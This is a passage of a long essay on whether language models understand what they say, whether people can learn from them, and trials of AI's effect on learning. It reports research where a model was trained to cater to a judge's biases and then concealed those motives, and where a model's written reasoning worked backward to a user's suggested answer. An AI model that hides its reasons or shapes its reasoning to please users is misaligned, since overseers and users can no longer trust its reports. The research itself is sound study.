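| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers reconstructed the map that the third model's routes implied. It had streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional mistakes by a model with a good map wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes as often as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

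The last column shows how the models handled detours. Each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with another legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. The model trained on shortest routes then nearly always failed to reach its destination by a valid route, although a probe could read its location correctly 91 per cent of the time. Having the right location in its activations was evidently not enough for it to recover from a detour. The model trained on random wandering handled detours well, even though its map was also faulty. A network can therefore have a useful grasp of a city without having an accurate map of it.

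The same tests revealed a difference between two Othello models that had looked alike on earlier tests. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. Expert games and efficient taxi routes leave out most possible positions, which may be why a network trained on them learns less about the whole structure.

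Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test in physics. They trained a model on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted where planets would go, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of gravitational force. According to Newton, this force is Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts it to a quarter. The model's force predictions implied a nonsensical law, which differed between samples of data. The model could predict orbits, roughly as Kepler did, but it hadn't found Newton's explanation of them.

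### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Networks sometimes find the principle behind their data. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is one full circle and 13 more, so the answer is 13.

The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as if it had memorized the examples. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

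When Nanda and colleagues examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a circle with 113 steps, 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which ends up 41.4 degrees past the starting point, at 13. The network does this with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of angles. It then gives every possible answer c a score,

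score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

and chooses the highest. Each k stands for a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. The right answer gets 1, the maximum, on every circle. On a slow circle its neighbours score almost as well, and on a fast circle some distant numbers do, so the network combines five circles. Three circles, with speeds picked for illustration, are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71:

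| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 2.17 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The network grokked only when training also penalised large weights, which made it harder for the network to keep memorised answers. The researchers disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the clock method had formed before the sudden improvement. The improvement came as training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the clock method.

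This is a clear case of compression in Wilkenfeld's sense, because one short method replaces a long list of sums. Beckmann and Queloz hold that it meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding an explanation. But the network's grasp is narrow. It learned only to add modulo 113, and nothing suggests that it could switch to a clock with 12 hours, as a pupil who understood clock arithmetic could. Some larger models use related methods more flexibly. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents numbers on circles and helps answer questions such as which month comes six months after August.

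### Whether a world model is enough

Even an accurate world model might not amount to understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) define a world model as a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They use three cases to argue that this leaves out much of what people mean by understanding.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can show that none of its neighbours fell, and that none of their neighbours hit them. But the domino stays up because 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about the position of any domino.

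The second case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in that order, as well as whether each step is correct. The third is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

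One could reply that a world model may also contain abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the theory, and its defenders have simply counted the understanding as part of the states. This is a good objection to the general claim that understanding is just having a world model. It is less of a problem for claims about a particular network, because researchers can look for a representation of primality and test whether the network uses it. Gupta and Pruthi claim only that tracking states isn't sufficient for understanding, not that AI systems can't understand.

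### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models are capable of all three kinds of understanding, but add that a large model typically uses several mechanisms at once to solve a problem. Some are general methods, and others are shallow shortcuts or memorised text. They compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

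A model can contain a sound mechanism that other mechanisms override. Researchers found that some models contain a circuit, a small group of connected parts, that handles the logic of a syllogism correctly. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the statements are, overrode the logical one.

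Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs and keeping those that matter for many. The model got worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. So the same model may recite with some of its parts and reason with others, which would make both sceptics and enthusiasts partly right.

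People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people can override them in favour of a simpler, more unified account, and that this is part of why we trust someone who understands a subject. A model's right answer gives us less reason to trust its next one, because we usually can't tell which mechanism produced the first. Potemkins, where a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, are less surprising if one mechanism produces the definition and another applies the concept.

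### Asking a model why it said something

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds ordinary numbers by a mixture of methods. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it got 95 for 36 + 59. One path estimated the total at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ended in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through changes to its weights that no text describes.

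The model also uses the last-digit path in other tasks. The same feature was active when the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Sometimes a model's explanation does match how it reached its answer. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question hadn't named this condition, but features for it were active in the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which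 fits a different diagnosis. Its first suggestion had therefore depended at least partly on pre-eclampsia, as it had explained.

Written reasoning can also be faithful or unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In one test, the model worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and kept that answer whatever the user suggested. In another, it worked backwards from the user's suggested answer and wrote steps that led to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the steps changed to reach the new answer.

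Training can teach a model to leave out its reasons. In an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to cater to the supposed biases of an automated judge, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then concealed these motives when asked. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers checked.

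These cases show that unfaithful explanations happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of how the model worked for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They also studied a simplified copy of the model, so they checked their results by intervening on the original.

When a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model writes a new passage based on the conversation so far. The passage may describe what produced the earlier answer, or it may just give a plausible reason for it, and the user can't tell which from how convincing it sounds. The explanation can be useful either way. For example, carrying the 1 is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and a pupil could learn it from a model that didn't use it and check it by doing the sum.

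The model's reply is a much poorer guide to what influenced the model, such as whether it agreed with a diagnosis only because the user had suggested it. To check, the user can describe the symptoms in a new conversation without suggesting a diagnosis and see whether the model gives the same one. Repeating the test helps, because a model's answers can vary by chance.

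## Whether people can gain knowledge or understanding from a source that lacks it

Users usually can't tell whether a model's answer came from a sound method or a shallow shortcut, so they may be trying to learn from a source that doesn't understand the subject or doesn't know the answer. Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of testimony, which means learning that something is true by being told it. People get most of their knowledge of history and distant countries this way.

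### The principle that speakers must have what they pass on

Nobody can lend money they don't have, and it seems just as obvious that nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Suppose a stranger guesses that the last train leaves at 11.40 and happens to be right. A traveller who believes the stranger has a true belief, but only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, examines a principle that captures this idea. For a speaker S, a hearer H and a claim p, it amounts to this:

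If H believes p solely because S testified to it, and H knows p, then S knows p.

A second principle concerns understanding:

If H's beliefs about something rest solely on S's testimony, and H comes to understand it, then S understands it.

Philosophers call these counter-closure principles. Closure principles describe how knowledge spreads from premises to the conclusions that someone competently draws from them. Counter-closure principles go the other way, from what someone ends up knowing back to its source. The word "solely" matters, because a traveller who also reads the timetable doesn't need the stranger to know anything. The principles are supposed to hold in every possible case, so a single convincing counterexample, even an invented one, refutes them.

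A similar principle, that knowledge gained by inference requires known premises, has a well-known counterexample. Someone with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at a good watch, reads 2:58 when it is really 2:57, and concludes that there is plenty of time. Nobody can know a false premise, but this person surely knows the conclusion, because "it's about 2:58" is true and supports it equally well. Suppose instead that someone believes a classmate owns a Ford because one classmate, Nogot, falsely claims to own one. If another classmate happens to own a Ford, the belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because no truth close to "Nogot owns a Ford" supports it. Errors in a chatbot's answers differ in the same way. A reader can learn that Japan has more people than Canada from population figures that are 1 per cent too high, but not from a citation to an article that doesn't exist.

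### Stella, Lilith and HealthBot-X

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave the best-known counterexample to the view that speakers can only pass on knowledge they have. Stella is a teacher and a young-Earth creationist. She knows the theory of evolution and the evidence for it, but her faith keeps her from believing it. She thinks teachers have a duty to present what the scientific evidence supports, so she teaches evolution accurately. Her pupils believe what she tells them, and Lackey holds that they come to know it. Stella doesn't know it herself, since knowing something normally requires believing it.

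Malfatti makes the same point about understanding with an invented teacher, Lilith, whose school asks her to give a seminar on climate change. She reads the right sources, understands their content and explains to her students in detail how greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet. Privately, she believes that the warming is natural and that a cooler period will follow. If it would be odd to say that Lilith understands climate change when she denies its cause, her students may have come to understand something that she doesn't.

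Baggio adds an imaginary medical system, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs. A patient named Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can say why. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends a blood test for a particular antibody. Tom's doctors review, come to believe and then confirm the suggestion, and treatment helps him.

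According to Baggio, the three cases have the same structure. In each, an audience accepts information because its source seems reliable, and the audience gains knowledge or understanding that the source lacks. Baggio thinks we could even swap the sources, putting HealthBot-X in front of Stella's class, without changing the result. If so, a source needs to do its job reliably, whatever it believes. But the cases also differ in important ways.

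| | Stella | Lilith | HealthBot-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes what it conveys | No | No | No, by assumption |
| Grasps the theory behind it | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Somebody already knew it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audience | Pupils | Students | Doctors |
| What keeps it accurate | Sense of duty | Sense of duty | Training and data |

The second row is the most important. Malfatti says that Lilith can draw conclusions from the theory that nobody else has drawn. On an ability-based account, that is excellent evidence that she understands it and is passing on understanding that she has. Baggio replies that she understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she hasn't made the theory part of her own view of the world. The distinction is reasonable, but her students hardly need the commitment she lacks. They need clear explanations and good answers to their questions, and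 she can provide both.

A harder case would be a supply teacher who reads Lilith's notes aloud without understanding them. The students could still learn that emissions cause warming, because the notes are reliable. Some might also come to understand why, if the notes contain a good explanation. But if a student asked why a brighter sun couldn't explain the same measurements, the supply teacher would have to rely on the notes for an answer, whereas Lilith could work one out.

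HealthBot-X could resemble either teacher. The evidence from real models doesn't settle which, because GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but not use it, while newer models have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Baggio's parallel therefore shows that a source can teach without believing what it conveys, but not that it can teach equally well without understanding it.

Malfatti considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Audi about teachers who would say whatever they were told to say. If Stella would have taught that the Earth is flat had the principal asked, what her pupils learned from her may not count as knowledge. Malfatti answers that Stella and Lilith would have refused, because they are firmly committed to following the best evidence. We can't assume that a chatbot has this commitment. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested,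 and an answer that would have changed with the user's opinion is a poor basis for knowledge even when it is right.

### Whether the source is only a conduit

One might object that Stella only passes on what her textbooks say, so they are the real source of her pupils' knowledge. Likewise, Tom's doctors might have learned his diagnosis from the blood test rather than from HealthBot-X. Following Lackey, Baggio replies that pupils could still learn from the textbooks if a creationist had written those too. He also argues that we would credit Stella with teaching her class if she believed in evolution, so denying her credit only because she doesn't begs the question.

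The reply about textbooks is less decisive than it looks. Somebody must have found out that species evolve, even if neither the teacher nor the textbook's author believes it. A weaker principle, which Baggio sets aside, requires only that the first person in a chain of testimony knows the claim being passed on. Stella's lesson satisfies this principle because biologists know what she teaches. A chatbot's answer about evolution plausibly satisfies it too, because biologists wrote much of the text the model learned from.

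HealthBot-X is a better counterexample to this weaker principle, because nobody knew what was wrong with Tom. Baggio adds a real program, AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures that biologists hadn't worked out. But Tom's doctors probably didn't rely solely on HealthBot-X, since they judged its suggestion using their own training and then confirmed it with a test. Baggio answers that they first gained a basic understanding from the system and then a better one from the test. Before the test, though, they may have had only a promising hypothesis.

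Baggio makes a similar argument with an imagined mathematical prodigy who presents a correct proof to experts without being committed to any of it. The experts may well come to understand the proof, but they can check each step themselves. Unlike Stella's pupils, neither audience has to rely on the source's word alone.

### Whether models know anything

The principles would not prevent people from learning from a chatbot that knew what it was writing about. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a survey of about 100 people, roughly half of them philosophers, on whether AI models know things. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent thought current models don't and 11 per cent thought they do. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent saying yes. When asked whether a model could know things in theory, 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer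 scientists said yes. The 11 per cent of philosophers who said current models know things is only five or six people, and models have changed a great deal since 2024.

Baggio's claim that HealthBot-X has no beliefs is also open to dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats whether models have beliefs as a question to investigate by examining their internal representations and dispositions to act. If models have beliefs, HealthBot-X is less like Stella and more like an ordinary expert.

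A source may know the answer without using that knowledge to respond. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, allows that we may credit chatbots with knowledge because they so often answer correctly, but argues that they don't base what they say on it. He attributes this disconnect to the way developers train models, and expects it to remain however much data they use. His general claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment on Dallas and the capital of Texas, in which changing a model's internal features changed its answer. His argument is more convincing for cases where a model contains the right information but something else, such as the user's opinion, determines its answer.

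### Whether anyone can be told how to understand

Baggio and Malfatti agree that whether people can gain understanding from a source that lacks it depends on what understanding is. If understanding why something happens just means knowing a correct explanation, an accurate enough chatbot could provide it by stating the explanation. Baggio thinks this definition is too weak, because it would count users as understanding explanations they could barely follow.

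Alison Hills has a stricter standard for understanding, which requires being able to reason with the explanation. People don't automatically gain that ability by hearing the explanation, so Hills doubts that testimony can pass on understanding in the way it passes on knowledge. Kenneth Boyd replies that people can easily gain some understanding from being told. For example, people who hear that a cup of coffee spilled because a knee knocked the table immediately understand why it spilled. A defender of Hills could say that these listeners already knew that a full cup can spill when the table moves, so they connected the facts themselves.

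When a teacher explains where the half in the formula for a triangle's area comes from, one pupil may see how two copies of the triangle fit together while another just memorizes the explanation for the test. Both heard the same words, so the difference must come from what each did with them.

If hearers have to make the connections themselves, nobody hands over understanding. The principle for understanding then loses most of its appeal, which came from the idea that speakers can't hand over what they don't have. The supply teacher with Lilith's notes can give students true statements in a helpful order, and a student can see how they fit together even if the teacher never has. A source that understands the subject is still valuable because, unlike a fixed set of notes, it can notice which connection a student has missed.

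### What a good teacher does

Malfatti argues that a teacher whose pupils are to understand a subject, and not just collect facts about it, needs something close to intellectual honesty, a stable disposition to say what the best available evidence supports. She doesn't require sincerity, since Stella and Lilith would teach worse if they said what they believed. She thinks a future chatbot trained only on the best information could have this disposition.

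She also requires epistemic empathy, the ability to see a subject from someone else's point of view without adopting it. In her example, a pupil on a school trip sees flamingos at Lake Constance and assumes that they escaped from a zoo. The teacher works out that the pupil must think the lake is too cold for wild flamingos. She says that there is no zoo nearby. To connect the flamingos with things the pupil already knows, the teacher points out that the class is wearing shirts in mid-November and mentions the green parrots they saw at school the week before. She suggests that the birds have moved because the climate is changing.

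When Malfatti told ChatGPT that she had seen wild flamingos at the lake and found it weird, it offered three explanations: the birds had strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity, or been released on purpose. She was impressed that it recognised a request for an explanation when she hadn't asked a question. It also rewrote the explanation for a four-year-old, comparing flamingos to travellers. But it didn't mention the climate, and it couldn't refer to the parrots because it had no information about her. Malfatti notes that it adapted to types of people but not to her as an individual, and expects that a system with more information about its user could do better.

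The last condition is epistemic care, which means valuing another person's intellectual well-being and acting to promote it. Care can mean refusing what a pupil asks for. Malfatti imagines a student who memorises isolated facts to win quiz nights, and thinks a caring teacher would try to interest the student in something better. Care also doesn't always require telling the strict truth. A five-year-old who thinks gravity pulls a ball down gains nothing from hearing about curved spacetime.

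To test whether ChatGPT cares, Malfatti told it that she thought the Earth was flat. It set out the scientific consensus and encouraged her to examine the evidence. When she asked for help convincing her friends, it listed arguments that flat-Earthers use, but warned her that scientific evidence doesn't support them. She concludes that it often behaves as a caring teacher would but can't care, because its responses don't come from valuing anyone's well-being.

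A few conversations with a 2024 system can show only that this behaviour is possible. The flat Earth is also an easy test, because the evidence against it is overwhelming and well known. A student who just wants the answer to a homework question would be a harder test, because training on people's preferences might favour giving the answer even if the student would learn more by working it out.

A pupil may not need the teacher to have the right motive as well as the right behaviour. Malfatti argues that motive matters because people who care are more reliable, since someone who helps only for money may stop when the money does. That is a good reason to be wary of a chatbot whose developer profits from keeping people in conversation. But on this argument, motive matters mainly as a guarantee of future behaviour, and we can test a chatbot's behaviour directly, including when a user presses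 it for bad advice.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* explains that they took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying. Liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs, whereas bullshitters, like a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound clever, may say something true but don't care whether it is.

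Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they are to produce text that sounds human, because that is what its designers built it to do. This indifference makes its output at least "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They think ChatGPT may produce this too, because it presents itself as an ordinary partner in conversation. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a failure of perception, and ChatGPT doesn't perceive anything.

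A rock also has no intention to tell the truth, yet people can learn from one, so the argument has to rely on what the system is for. The claim that models exist only to produce convincing text fits pre-training much better than training on code that must pass tests. Preference tuning gives the claim more support, because it can reward flattery.

*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that calling chatbot output bullshit has implausible implications and undermines efforts to teach students to use these systems carefully. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* describes teachers who accept that the systems make errors and train students to question their output. The label may be a good way to warn people away from chatbots, but it may be less helpful to students who will use them anyway.

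Fisher proposes a definition of bullshitting that requires no attitude. A model bullshits if it answers a factual question when nothing has checked whether the answer is true. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond, and it invented a 1992 garden party with photographers. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of such an event. On Fisher's definition, developers can reduce bullshitting by adding checks, so it is not a permanent feature of language models.

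Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that AI systems produce bullshit and asks whether people can learn from it anyway. He first considers a friend who likes to pass for an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. If the friend says he slept three hours, we learn that he slept more than three, because his lies have a known connection to the truth. If he just made up a number, we would learn nothing.

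Landes then imagines standing in front of Monet's haystack paintings, bored and trying to sound clever. He says that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and sees that this is right. When Landes confesses that he was bluffing, the companion still has reason to believe the claim, because the evidence is in the painting. Landes concludes that people can learn from chatbots about whatever is within their "epistemic reach", meaning what they could find out for themselves with enough effort. This includes programs they can run and moral arguments they can think through.

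This is good advice, but indifference alone doesn't justify it. We learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though the thermometer is indifferent to it. The friend's made-up number is useless because it isn't connected with how long he slept, whereas a model's answers can be strongly connected with the facts even if the model doesn't care about them. If a model is nearly always right about capital cities, a user who has good reason to think so can learn the capital of Canada from it without checking an atlas.

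Checking is also hard. Code that passes three tests may fail a fourth. Landes reports that when GPT-4o gave advice on a moral dilemma, he said "oh" aloud and his uncertainty disappeared. The advice may have been excellent, but conspiracy theories can produce the same feeling of insight. To check the advice, he would have needed to look for the best objection to it.

### Treating a model as a speaker or as an instrument

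Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses a distinction between informants, such as a person who tells us the time, and indicators, such as a clock. Almotahari argues that models can't be informants of the human kind because they can't make assertions. On this view, making an assertion requires being able to cooperate. Cooperative speakers respect their listeners, in that they take account of what the listeners want to know and try to get it right for them. Anyone who shows us this respect in a conversation deserves it in return. We don't owe it to current models, so they can't be showing it to us.

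Defenders of AI assertion point out that airport passengers learn the gate number equally well whether an employee or a computer announces it. Almotahari holds that the two nevertheless pass on knowledge in different ways. That may be so, but the example suggests that the passengers' knowledge depends on whether the announcements are reliable, not on whether the voice respects them. The announcements are reliable partly because of airport staff who do care whether passengers find their gate.

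Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models lack. Baggio, by contrast, defends AI testimony by comparing a model to a heart. We can't blame a heart, but we can judge whether it pumps blood reliably, just as we can judge whether a medical AI system gives accurate information under normal conditions. Baggio calls a system that does this a good testifier, but we judge instruments by the same standard.

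Neither classification shows that people can't learn from models. If models testify, Stella's case gives us reason to doubt that they must know something for us to learn it from them. If they don't, the counter-closure principles for testimony don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a clock. But what users need to do to learn from a model depends on how they treat it.

People who rely on a speaker usually need some reason to think the speaker is competent and honest. A doctor has a licence and a reputation, and has to answer for bad advice. Patients can also ask the doctor to explain a diagnosis and learn something about how the doctor reached it. A chatbot's fluent, helpful manner encourages the same trust without the same grounds for it, and the chatbot's explanation of an answer may not match how it produced that answer.

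Someone who relies on an instrument needs to know what it measures, how often it goes wrong and in what conditions. Suppose a program flags a rare disease in 95 per cent of people who have it and 1 per cent of people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the program will flag 95 people who are ill and 9,999 who are well in a population of a million, so fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged have the disease. But among patients with a particular medical history, one in ten of whom has the disease, about 91 per cent of those flagged have it. How much confidence a flag deserves therefore depends on how common the disease is among similar patients, which the user has to learn from outside the program.

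A chatbot's error rate varies with the subject and even with the wording of the question, so its errors are harder to correct for than those of an instrument that is always off by the same amount. If a thermometer always reads two degrees high, its owner can subtract two. Users can check a chatbot's answer by asking again in different words or by comparing it with a source that doesn't share its training data. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

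A reader can sometimes learn from an explanation without judging its source. A proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees works equally well whether it comes from a mathematician, a chatbot or an unsigned sheet of paper, provided the reader can follow every step. Few explanations of history or medicine are like this, because they also rely on facts that the reader has to accept from someone else.

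## Experiments on what people learn with AI

A clear explanation can teach people who work through it, even if its source understands nothing. Experiments can show whether people work through what an AI system writes or just use the answer. Some randomised trials found that AI helped people learn, while others found that it made no difference or left them knowing less.

### Testing people without the AI

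A good essay written with AI shows what the student and the AI can do together. To find out what the student has learned, researchers have to take the AI away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in what a person can do unaided as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is the person's ability before a period of using AI and K₁ is their ability afterwards. A thorough test of K₁ comes after a delay and includes unfamiliar problems. The quality of the work people produce with AI is a separate quantity. A pupil who copies ten correct answers from a chatbot hands in a perfect worksheet, but ΔK may be zero.

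Psychologists have found that learning often lasts longer when practice forces people to recall things and to find and correct their own mistakes. They call these "desirable difficulties". An AI system that removes them may improve people's performance during practice but reduce how much they learn.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, distinguish two effects of AI on learning. It can change how long students study, and it can change how much they learn in that time. Put simply,

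amount learned = hours of study × amount learned per hour

Suppose a student learns 10 Spanish words an hour and studies for three hours, learning 30 words in total. With AI, the student learns 12 words an hour but finishes the homework after two hours, learning 24. A trial would correctly find that AI increased learning by 20 per cent if it fixed the study time, or that AI reduced learning by 20 per cent if it let students stop when they had finished.

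Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 61 per cent of it.

### Learning a topic in a fixed time

Contractor and Reyes kept study time equal to measure learning per hour. Their participants, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone could search the web, and about half could also use ChatGPT. They then took a five-question test without any help. A week later they came back for a ten-question test and another essay, again without AI.

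Students with access to ChatGPT scored about 63.5 per cent on the first test, compared with 56.3 per cent for those without, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. After a week the scores were 53.9 and 50.0 per cent, a gain of 0.21. About 30 per cent of the students with access never used it, so the gains for those who did were probably larger.

Both results should be treated with caution. More students in the ChatGPT group admitted to using forbidden help during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15. In the second session, nobody reported cheating and the supervisors caught nobody, but the result from that session is statistically weaker. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time.

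A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. Augmentation means using AI to help with one's own work, for example by having it explain a concept, while automation means having AI do the work. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was above or below the students without AI.

| Type of use | Students | First test | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
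|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The automation users handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes suggest that handing over the writing removes an incentive to learn, because students who write their own essays have to learn about the topic to write a good one. But there were only seven automation users, too few to show whether automation left students worse off than having no AI. That count is also uncertain, since a language model that classified the same conversations found 18. Students who used AI in both ways did about as well a week later as those who used it only for help, so having AI write some of the essay didn't obviously cancel the benefit of its explanations.

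In seven experiments with 10,462 people, Melumad and Yun (2025, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*) compared learning from an AI summary with learning from ordinary web links. One topic was growing a vegetable garden (Science News, *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*). Participants then wrote advice on the topic for someone else. Those who had read AI summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, even when the summaries and the links contained the same core facts. They also said they had learned less deeply, and adding live web links to the summaries didn't remove this difference.

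According to infoDOCKET's *AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy than the advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun think people learn more from web links because they have to find the relevant information and put it together themselves.

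Participants who wrote sparse advice may have known more than they wrote, however, since people who have just read a tidy summary may see little point in writing another. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. At Middlebury, by contrast, each correct answer earned students a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. The Middlebury students could also use ChatGPT and the web together, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

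### Practising a skill when AI can supply the answer

ChatGPT could write the Middlebury students' essays, but their tests covered topics such as gene editing. In maths practice, AI can solve the same kinds of problems that students will have to solve in the exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

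Fan reports that students who practised with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. If the students without AI averaged 30 marks in the exam, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 25. Bastani and colleagues say the GPT Base students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

Students who used GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but about the same on the exam. The hints apparently prevented the harm, but there was no sign that they helped students learn more than a textbook did. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were working very well.

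Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how well people work without it afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Two used fraction problems, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

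| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5, so more weak participants may have remained in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened participants at the start with a test taken without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

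Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people have stopped trying, because there was no penalty for wrong answers. They suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working alone starts to feel slow. People took the tests right after losing access to the AI, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts for days or is only brief annoyance. Pay didn't depend on right answers, and students who need to pass a course might try harder.

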